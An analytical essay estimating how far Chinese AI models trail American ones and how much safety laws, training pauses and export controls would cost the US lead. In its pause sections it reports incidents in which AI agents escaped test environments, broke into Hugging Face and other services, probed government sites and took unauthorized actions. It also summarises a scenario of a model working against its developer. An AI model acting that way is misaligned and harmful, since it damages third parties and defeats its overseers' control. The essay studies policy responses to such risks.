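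This mistake is just as easy to make in the other direction. On the day K3.1 Pro went on sale, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all had 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. A reader of that ranking could have concluded that the lead was nearly gone. By early December Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro. A lead averaged over several releases is a better basis for a law that will last for years.

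It is uncertain whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, a change too small to mean much. The tracker shows the gap narrowing to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has said that the gap may be widening. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

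### Cybersecurity and practical use

The lead in the fields that matter most to a government can be larger or smaller than a general index shows. In cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which bases the figure on Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Earlier tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the best open-weight models through most of 2025.

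Tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, suggest that China is less far behind in cybersecurity than in AI overall. CAISI found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about as good overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The lag was therefore about two months shorter in cybersecurity. CAISI still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

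| Source | Chinese model | What was compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis' main index | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall tests | about 6 |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | about 3 |

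For some dangers, the lead matters less than what the weaker model can already do. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A Firefox user waiting for the update is exposed to such an attack even if American models are six months ahead.

Nobody has a comparable measure, in months, of the gap between the two countries in using AI in the economy and the armed forces. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects this to be China's strongest area because it already leads in most advanced manufacturing. The available statistics on use are poor. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, are Chinese, but its figures miss most people who use Claude, because they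 reach it in other ways. Benchmark scores do not show who leads in use either, since SemiAnalysis found that few people used R1 for valuable work, whereas newer Chinese models are good enough for it.

Bauschard suggests judging a lead by whether it changes what one country can do to the other. The advantage has to work outside benchmarks, survive the other side's countermeasures and last beyond the next model release. By that standard, China would have a serious lead if it had a system that could attack American infrastructure undetected, even if American models topped every general ranking.

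### Why ten times the compute has not produced a longer lead

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper from the research group Forethought. Parrack regards this, more than a research lead of a few months, as the real American advantage. Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, which benchmarks don't measure. If both countries had equally good models and used the same share of their compute to run them, the United States could put about nine times as many AI workers into its laboratories, companies and armed forces.

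Alexander offers a rule for turning a compute advantage into time: ten times the compute is worth one to two years. As a formula,

lead = T × log10(compute ratio), with T between 12 and 24 months

The lead in time grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, so each further tenfold advantage adds the same amount of time. Twice the compute gives a lead of about four to seven months, nine times gives 11 to 23 months, and ten times gives 12 to 24 months.

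This conflicts sharply with the benchmarks. Run backwards, the formula implies that a country with a three-month lead has only 1.3 to 1.8 times its rival's compute, and even one with a six-month lead has only 1.8 to 3.2 times as much.

Part of the explanation is that American companies have models the public cannot use. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The first public model of about the same ability, Fable 5, came out on 9 June, 105 days later. If the same delay applied today, Raschka's three months would become six and a half. People who quote the public gap often forget this delay, although a company's internal models help build its next model. Chinese companies also use their models before releasing them, so only the difference between the two delays adds to the American lead. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in America might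 add a month. Reliable dates for when models on each side first reached a given score internally would show how much of the lead is hidden.

Benchmarks may also understate the lead, because developers who are behind know which tests will attract attention and can train for them. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight with secret questions. The choice of tests also matters a lot. In Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks reported, but these included no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. If developers are training for well-known tests, Chinese models should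 fall further behind on tests written after their release.

Copying could account for much of the rest. Alexander's rule implies that Chinese developers with a tenth of the compute must get 5.6 to 7.5 times as much out of each chip to stay within three months of American ones, or 3.2 to 5.6 times as much to stay within six months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation could let a developer get several times as much out of its compute, though probably not ten times as much. If copying is the main reason for the short lag, Chinese progress should slow noticeably when American companies withhold their best models or block distillation.

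The rule itself is probably too generous to compute, because it leaves out better training methods. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, OpenAI used only about three times as much compute to train GPT-5 as it had used for GPT-4. Alexander's rule would make that worth six to twelve months, yet the two models came out 29 months apart and differ by 24 ECI points. Better methods and data must have produced much of the improvement, and Chinese developers can use many of the same methods. If compute at the frontier grows g-fold each year, and better methods make each unit of compute a-fold more productive for both countries, then

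lead in months = 12 × log10(compute ratio) ÷ (log10 g + log10 a)

Alexander's range of 12 to 24 months for a tenfold compute advantage corresponds to compute growing between 3.2-fold and tenfold a year with no improvement in methods. If methods also tripled the value of compute each year, the same advantage would be worth 8 to 12 months.

Individual models also fit the rule badly. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, and came within two ECI points of it less than six months later. xAI's Grok 4 used more than 80 times as much compute as K2.5 but scored slightly lower. The American compute figures are speculative, and K2.5 may owe some of its score to copying, but a developer can clearly waste a large compute advantage. If the American share of compute keeps growing and the lag on secret tests does not, that will be strong evidence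 against the rule.

National totals also overstate what any one developer has, because several American companies divide the country's compute. If four companies shared it equally while China pooled all of its compute in one project, a ninefold American advantage would shrink to 2.25 to 1, worth only four to eight months under Alexander's rule. China also has several competing developers, so this calculation describes a risk if China pools its compute and explains little of the present gap.

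With these corrections, the estimates mostly agree. Secret benchmarks give a lag of eight to ten months, and the compute rule gives eight to twelve once it allows for shared methods. This agreement depends on an assumed rate of improvement and an undated set of benchmarks, so it does not establish a nine-month lead, but it suggests that three months is more likely a low estimate than a middle one.

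How much the United States could safely slow down depends on which explanation is right. American companies have more time than the public scores suggest if they are hiding better models, but they may not if the rule simply overrates compute. A slowdown would also leave Chinese developers less to copy, so in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) recommend asking how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate the abilities that China gets from its own chips, researchers and data from those it gets from American models, smuggled chips and espionage. A Chinese developer that is three months behind with the help of American models might need much longer than three months to pass those models without that help.

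## Estimating how much a safety measure slows American developers

A safety measure reduces the American lead only by as much as it delays developers' progress, which can be much less than the measure's length. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A measure that applies again to every new model can delay progress by more than its length.

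### What a measure stops, and for whom

Developers use a new model inside the company before releasing it to customers, so a rule that delays only the release still lets them use the model in their own research. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay of this kind. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. Each day of delay shortens the American lead in public models, which is the lead Raschka measures, by a day. It shortens the lead in what companies can build by much less, unless they need the lost revenue or user feedback for their next model.

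Delaying training delays the model itself, although researchers can look for better methods in the meantime. Delaying research slows developers the most, because it delays the methods as well.

The slowdown also depends on how many companies have to comply. If only one stops, the American frontier falls back no further than the next American company. In late October, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 topped the Artificial Analysis ranking, a pause by OpenAI or Google alone would have left the top American score unchanged, though the pausing company might have lost customers. A law that binds every American developer leaves no unrestricted American company to limit the slowdown.

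A company that stops a large training run still has its chips and engineers. If it uses them for smaller experiments that also improve capabilities, it loses less time than the pause lasts. It may also make up lost time afterwards. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), gives this as a reason not to block training, since developers would keep finding better methods and could apply them all at once when training restarted. Researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang.

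These considerations give a rough formula:

days of lead lost = days the measure lasts × share of progress it stops × share of the loss never made up

A 30-day halt that stopped half of all progress would set developers back 15 days, or 10 if they later made up a third of the loss. If a measure applies to each new model, the delays add up. A measure that causes little delay usually also gains little time for safety work, unless the company uses the delay to fix something.

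### The cost of testing and reporting

Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act at about 1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Alexander started by estimating the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test public models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for the same work at OpenAI because large companies pay higher salaries. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People who work at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a figure ten times as high, or about 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, the demands he expects next.

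Alexander's rule that ten times the compute is worth one to two years turns these percentages into time. If the money comes out of the compute budget, a fractional cost increase of c reduces the lead by

lead lost = T × log10(1 + c), with T between 12 and 24 months

| Added cost of training | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2–3 days |
| 2% | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 2–4 weeks |
| 20% | 1–2 months |

A 2% increase shortens America's lead by the same number of days whether its compute advantage is large or small. If better methods reduce the value of a tenfold advantage to between 8 and 12 months, a 2% increase shortens the lead by only two or three days, and a 10% increase by 10 to 15 days.

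Alexander's percentages depend heavily on his forecast of training costs. If a training run cost $2.5 billion, the same tests would add 1%, and the tenfold allowance for staff and delay would bring the total to 10%. A share of the budget is also a poor measure of delay. If a developer must finish a three-week test before releasing a model, the American lead in public models shrinks by three weeks, however cheap the test is. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't make developers wait for a regulator's approval.

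Companies' reports on their own safeguards suggest that strict ones can add far more than 2% overhead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the compute it monitors. Software checks every fragment of text a model produces and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious security breach within 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity.

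If this overhead applied to all of a company's compute, the company would lose one to two months of its lead under Alexander's rule. But OpenAI monitors only some of the work that uses its models. If that work used a quarter of its compute, the overhead would be 5%, or about one to two weeks. OpenAI also writes that new security requirements for its research systems caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is the best evidence that Alexander's estimate would be too low for stricter rules. It is weaker evidence about SB 53, because OpenAI adopted these safeguards on its own after its models broke into another company's systems. A law that later required similar monitoring would slow OpenAI only a little further, but would do more to slow rivals without such a system.

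Safety work also takes up staff. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability after its models broke out of test environments. Since these engineers had worked on products, the move probably slowed new features more than it slowed frontier research.

Legal risk varies greatly from law to law. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial next to a multibillion-dollar training run. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, or 6% of a $25 billion training run. Only a company that breaks the rules pays, but the risk of a fine could lead a cautious legal department to delay a release, and a testing budget would not include that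 delay.

### Whether many small rules add up

An opponent might accept that each rule costs little but worry about the combined cost of many. Ten rules that each added 1% to training costs would together add about 10.5% and use up roughly two to four and a half weeks of lead. Ten rules that each added 10% would multiply the cost by 2.6 and use up five to ten months, more than the whole lead in public models. Alexander considers this possibility and replies that export controls affect the balance with China far more. He may be right about export controls, but ten rules that each added 10% would still be expensive.

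Safety laws overlap, so complying with several costs less than the sum of complying with each separately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single document for both SB 53 and the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, the company's existing safety policy, so OpenAI had already done part of the work. A company that complies with either SB 53 or the RAISE Act has done most of what the other requires. Some duplication remains, because OpenAI's own policy may define catastrophic risk differently from the laws and does not use their compute thresholds.

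Waiting periods can add up when they run one after another. If three governments each required 30 days with a model before its release, a developer could give all three access at once and finish in 30 days. If each government waited for the previous one to finish, the wait would be 90 days. An estimate of the delay from a new law therefore needs to account for whether its deadlines can run alongside existing ones.

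Other AI laws barely affect frontier training but could still weaken the United States against China. Alexander's example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024. It requires schools, hospitals, employers and other organisations that use AI for important decisions to assess every year whether their systems discriminate. They must also tell the people affected and let them appeal. A hospital that finds this too burdensome may not adopt AI at all, and small start-ups may give up markets to large companies with good lawyers. If China's main advantage is putting AI to use quickly, the China argument is a stronger objection to a law like Colorado's than to SB 53.

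### What companies and the government stopped in 2026

Developers and the US government halted frontier work or withdrew models several times in 2026, so there is now some experience to compare with the estimates.

| When | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | 19 days |
| Summer | Some higher-risk training at Anthropic | Several weeks |
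| Summer, announced 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| Announced 25 September, ended 1 October | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | At least six days |
| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks |

The US Commerce Department imposed the June withdrawal, using export controls to force Anthropic to take down the models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The withdrawal lasted longer than OpenAI's September pause, although the administration had argued that slowing American companies would help China. Losing customers for 19 days is expensive, but a withdrawal doesn't by itself prevent a company from training the next model.

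OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July. Its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Smaller training runs continued, so the company as a whole lost less than two weeks of progress. Some projects were delayed longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned run and much of the research involving its new model Astra were still on hold. The company was moving research projects to more secure systems one by one, starting with those on safety and alignment.

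At the time, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed a pause of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests. Most of the training had resumed by then. Outsiders had not noticed the pause, which suggests that halting part of a company's training for a few weeks has no obvious effect on its public position.

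OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an AI agent in a closed test environment used a gap in the network filters to reach a public chatbot on the internet. 北京商报 reported that on 25 September OpenAI announced it had stopped training its most advanced models, evaluating them, and running them with tools, while ChatGPT continued as usual. The company abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped and planned to start a new one, so it may have lost more time than the pause lasted. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training restarted on 1 October, six days after the announcement. During the pause, the company cut its frontier training off from the internet.

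Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. In the same week, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot. OpenAI, one of the leading American developers, had just paused. No one can say how much this reduced the American lead, because the index scores analysts use to measure the gap are too imprecise to show the effect of so short a pause.

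### Why a six-week delay may cost only three days

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining illustrates the difference between how long a safety measure lasts and how much it slows a developer. Lotz (2026) reported the decision on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A day later, Lifland published the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and added that this was probably slightly too low.

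The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can look for better training methods during the six weeks and use them when pretraining starts in January. Chips that would have trained the new model can run experiments instead. What Anthropic does lose is the help of the new model, which would have sped up research if it had arrived on time. A simple formula for that loss is

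days lost = days of delay × (1 − 1/g)

where g is how many times as fast research would go with the new model as with the old one. A delay of 42 days costs two to three days if the new model would make research 5% to 8% faster. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but this shows roughly how small the benefit of having the new model sooner must be for such a result.

A wait before internal use also leaves researchers with the previous model, but the wait recurs with every generation. It will matter most when AI does much of the research and a new model makes a large difference. Suppose each new model made research 50% faster. Researchers could then do in 40 days what takes 60 with the old model, so each 60-day wait would set them back 20 days. Over six generations, the delay would total 120 days. Gould and Bostock similarly forecast that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence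 by 126 days.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridicules the offer and supposes for the sake of argument that AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. If all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add up to an 84-day delay. Because research continues during the waits, forecasts of the delay are much lower. Gould and Bostock expect 37 days. Lifland expects the full automation of AI research to be delayed by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

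These forecasts support each other less than they seem to, because Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model. If that model overstates how much progress researchers can make without a new pretrained model, Anthropic's six-week delay will set its research back by much more than three days. The delay could also affect Anthropic's business more than its research. Its next model might reach customers up to six weeks late, and comparisons of public models would then show a smaller American lead. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Investors did not seem alarmed this time. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

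### When every American company has to wait

A law would also bind other American companies, so it could reduce the American lead much more than anything Anthropic does alone. If Congress imposed Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days on every American developer, and progress slowed by the full length of the wait, the measure would use up between 65% and 97% of the 93-day lead that Raschka found in December. Opponents of the wait have no stronger figure than this, and it doesn't depend on exaggerating what the law would do.

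The forecast of 126 days, which adds up the effects of several waits, is longer than the whole lead in public models. If companies' unreleased models bring the real lead to six and a half months, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up 30% to 45% of it, and a delay of 126 days about 64%. With a nine-month lead, the shares would be 22% to 33% and 46%. Someone who trusts the three-month figure therefore has good reason to oppose the wait unless China would also slow down, while someone who believes in a nine-month lead can support it and expect about half of the lead to remain. The loss would also build up over several generations of models, which would give Congress time to shorten the wait if the gap closed faster than expected.

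The law's wording could make the delay much shorter. Lifland's forecast for a wait of 60 to 90 days assumes, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements. annawang suggests comparing each new version with the last one that completed the wait, so that small improvements would eventually add up to enough to trigger a new wait. The wait would begin when the developer sent an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. During the wait, the developer could keep training the model but could use it only for safety testing. The wait would initially last ten days and might rise to 90. Filing early versions would let some of the wait overlap with training.

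The ranking below assumes that each measure binds every American frontier developer and that China doesn't slow down. The figures for the first three measures come from Alexander's cost estimates, and the figures for the wait before internal use come from the AI Futures Project's model.

| Measure | What it mainly holds up | Likely loss of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and whistleblower rules | Staff time | Less than 3 days |
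| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Staff time and some compute | 2–3 days, including disclosure |
| Outside audits | Staff time, and release if auditors are slow | 3–6 days, including the rules above |
| 30-day wait before release | Public release | Up to 30 days in public models, much less in research |
| 60–90 day wait before internal use | Research with the newest model | 2–5 months |
| Cap that halves the compute companies may use | Training and experiments | 4–7 months |
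| One-year halt to frontier training | All new frontier models | Up to 12 months |

The details of a measure can change this order. An audit without a deadline could delay a release longer than a 30-day wait would. Under Alexander's rule, a cap that cut compute by 10% would set American developers back about two and a half to five weeks, less than most estimates for the wait before internal use. But a fixed cap would set them back further every year if Chinese developers kept adding chips.

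How much a one-year halt would delay American developers depends on how much research continues. If their researchers kept improving their methods and made up a quarter of the lost time after training resumed, the delay would be nine months. They would have to make up more than three-quarters of the year to keep any of a three-month lead. Opponents can reasonably say that a halt this long would probably end the American lead if China carried on at its present speed, but they cannot use the same figures against a testing law that delays developers by less than a week.

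### China's experience with its own rules

China has regulated AI more heavily than the United States for years, so it is the obvious place to look for harm from regulation. Its main rules on generative AI took effect in mid-2023. As Sheehan explains, companies must register models with the government before offering them to the public and test them with thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from incitement to subvert state power to age discrimination. At least 90% of the answers must be "correct", and companies must screen their training data in a similar way.

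These rules slowed companies down at first. Some waited several months for approval to release their models. Others decided the requirements were too heavy and turned from generative AI to industrial uses of AI. Chinese companies still largely caught up, even though their best models were far behind when the rules took effect and the gap looked likely to grow. They did so while the government added further rules on subjects such as labelling AI-generated content and protecting users from psychological harm.

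Sheehan thinks capital, skilled researchers and compute matter far more than policy, and he credits much of this success to China's large supply of researchers and its big technology companies, not to regulation. He also thinks China's approach to regulation limited the damage. The government issued narrow rules quickly, revised them often and left many details to technical standards that companies helped write. Regulators understood little about algorithms in 2022 but learned from years of meetings with developers, and enforcement became more streamlined. The delays of the first year may therefore overstate how much the rules slowed developers later.

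China's record shows that AI companies can progress rapidly under heavy regulation. Anyone who claims that a light testing law must end America's lead has to explain why much heavier duties did not stop China from catching up. But nobody knows how far Chinese companies would have got without those rules. They might have caught up sooner, and some of the companies that left generative AI might have built good models.

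The Chinese rules also differ from the strictest American proposals. They apply to models that companies offer to the public, so a developer waiting for approval could go on training and doing research. Those American proposals would interfere with that work by delaying internal use or halting training. Chinese companies, as fast followers, could also make up some of their lost time by copying, an option that American companies at the frontier would not have.

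## Whether a lead in computing power can be spent on safety

A country with a two-year lead can accept a delay of a few months more easily than a country with a three-month lead. The US government's main tool for lengthening its lead is export controls, which limit how much compute Chinese developers can get. Some advocates of restraint want to tighten the controls and use the extra time for safety work.

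### How the controls limit Chinese compute

The controls cover finished chips, the machines that make them and the memory they depend on. A chip needs a licence if its processing performance exceeds a set limit, and Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, exceeds that limit almost tenfold. The most important machines are lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the densest circuits, so its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to use an older technique. The controlled memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data as fast as the processor can use it.

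The older technique wastes a lot of silicon. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours strict controls, cites estimates that 5% to 20% of the AI chips made for Huawei work, compared with 60% to 80% of Nvidia's. Memory limits production even more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined processing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output will equal 23 million H100s. About 510,000 of Huawei's chips use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

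Smugglers make up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis found that the restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China together needed more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, which is more than a typical nuclear reactor produces.

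Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia. They could train models on these chips without importing them.

### From the first controls to the Shenzhen summit

The Commerce Department introduced the controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In December 2024 it added rules on HBM and more types of chip-making equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The following month the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

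Trump's policy on selling chips directly to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within export limits, but by summer it had agreed to grant the licences. Chinese regulators then barred companies from buying the chip. In November Trump refused to let China have Blackwell chips, Nvidia's best at the time. In December he allowed sales of the H200, a previous-generation chip almost six times as powerful as the H20.

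The rule for those sales came out on 13 January 2026, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, and limited their volume. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had argued that the number of chips sold would matter most, because developers need many chips for research and serving customers as well as for training.

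The United States most recently tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips on 16 November 2026, as Trump set off for Shenzhen. Reporters had found that the Commerce Department was failing to curb smuggling and foreign rentals, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

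Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rules now in force. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more compute than about 760 H100s. Data centres already over this limit have 90 days to get a licence. To assemble 100,000 H100s without one, a Chinese developer would have to rent from more than 130 unconnected data centres, and chips spread out this way would be useless for a single large training run. Sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

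The rule still has gaps. It exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems and also train large AI models, so officials will have to work out which chips are used for which purpose. The rule also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting model weights. The law firm's list of changes omits the January policy on H200s, so limited direct sales still appear possible. But the rule quickly affected rentals. By 5 December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled.

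### What the controls are worth in months

In October 2025 the Institute for Progress projected how much compute each country would add in 2026. It measured output in B300s, Nvidia's best chip at the time, and assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million and Chinese companies 167,000. A quarter of the American chips would go to US partners. If none reached China, the United States would add

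0.75 × 6,890,000 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

times as much compute as China. If smugglers took 4% of American output, the share that the institute estimated for 2024, the ratio would fall to between 11.2 and 11.7, which Astral Codex Ten rounds to ten.

The institute then considered sales of the B30A, a proposed chip for the Chinese market with half the B300's performance at about half the price. If China bought 45% of Nvidia's planned output as B30As, the United States would add only 1.7 to 2.4 times as much compute as China. In the most extreme case, where other American chip designers also sold freely, China would add slightly more compute than the United States.

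The table uses the rule that ten times the compute is worth one to two years. A country keeps its old chips when it adds new ones, so it would take several years at the same ratio to reach the leads in the third column. The last column shows total compute after one year if the United States starts with nine times as much as China and its total grows 2.5-fold. Sales of AI compute have grown at about that rate each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

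| Chips reaching China | New US compute ÷ new Chinese compute | Lead if that ratio lasts | Total compute after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 18–36 months | 16 to 1 |
| Smuggled chips only | 11 | 12–25 months | 10 to 1 |
| B30As sold freely | 2 | 4–7 months | 3 to 1 |

A testing law that adds 2% to the cost of training shortens the lead by three to six days. One year of smuggling at the projected rate shortens it by two to five months, more than 20 times as much. A year of unrestricted sales would shorten it by another 6 to 13 months. The same rule converts all these figures into time, so the comparison holds however many months of lead a tenfold compute advantage gives. If the testing law added 10% to training costs, smuggling would still shorten the lead by more than four times as much.

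Both countries' chipmakers have produced more in 2026 than the institute expected. It had assumed that all Chinese chipmakers together would make the equivalent of about 0.63 million H100s, and Nvidia 16 million. Epoch AI's estimates are about 40% higher for Nvidia and 40% higher for Huawei alone. If other Chinese companies made half as much as Huawei, as the institute assumed, the United States would have added about 21 times as much compute as China without smuggling, and nine or ten times as much with it.

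H200 sales could have lowered the ratio further, to about seven if Chinese customers had bought the full million. They may have bought far fewer. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a dispute in China over whether to buy the chips or wait for domestic ones. The projections also count chips by buyer, so they leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. If Chinese companies had rented a tenth of the chips that went to US partners, on top of buying the full million H200s, the ratio would have been between five and six.

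A plausible range for 2026 is therefore five to ten, which is a lead of about eight months to two years under the compute rule. Epoch AI's count of all AI compute since 2022 fits this range, with 72% in the United States and about 10% in China. The projection of 31 is an estimate of what perfect enforcement might have achieved. It is also uncertain, since the Institute for Progress' update two months later, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), gave a range of 21 to 49, depending on whether developers can use a faster but less precise kind of arithmetic that Blackwell chips offer.

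### Holding a margin and then using it

Spending the lead means using time or compute gained over a rival for safety work, which shrinks the lead. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States build a healthy lead and be ready to spend part of it while AI takes over AI research, if researchers then need more time to make the systems safe. They would have that choice with a lead of a year or two, but not with a lead of a month or two.

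*AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander, Lifland and others wrote and the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how this might happen. The leading American company finds evidence that its best model is working against it. In one of the two endings, the company restricts the model, then shuts it down and returns to an older one that its staff can monitor. The government gives the company much of the compute belonging to other American companies, so that it can build safer models before a Chinese project a few months behind overtakes it. In the other ending, the company carries on despite the evidence and loses control. A scenario can show that a plan is coherent, but it is not evidence that a real company would have enough time to carry it out.

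Amodei's plan is a present-day version of this approach. He would slow American companies by no more than their lead over China. In the same September essay, he asked Washington to stop selling China chips and chip-making equipment and to crack down on chip smuggling and chip rentals abroad.

A country can use a lead in compute, as well as a lead in time, for safety work. If the United States had ten times China's compute and moved half of it from building more capable models to safety research, it would still have five times as much for capabilities. Under the compute rule, that would shorten its lead by 4 to 7 months, leaving 8 to 17 months. If it had only twice China's compute, moving half to safety would leave it with no advantage. Chip sales to China therefore directly affect how much safety work the United States can do without losing its lead.

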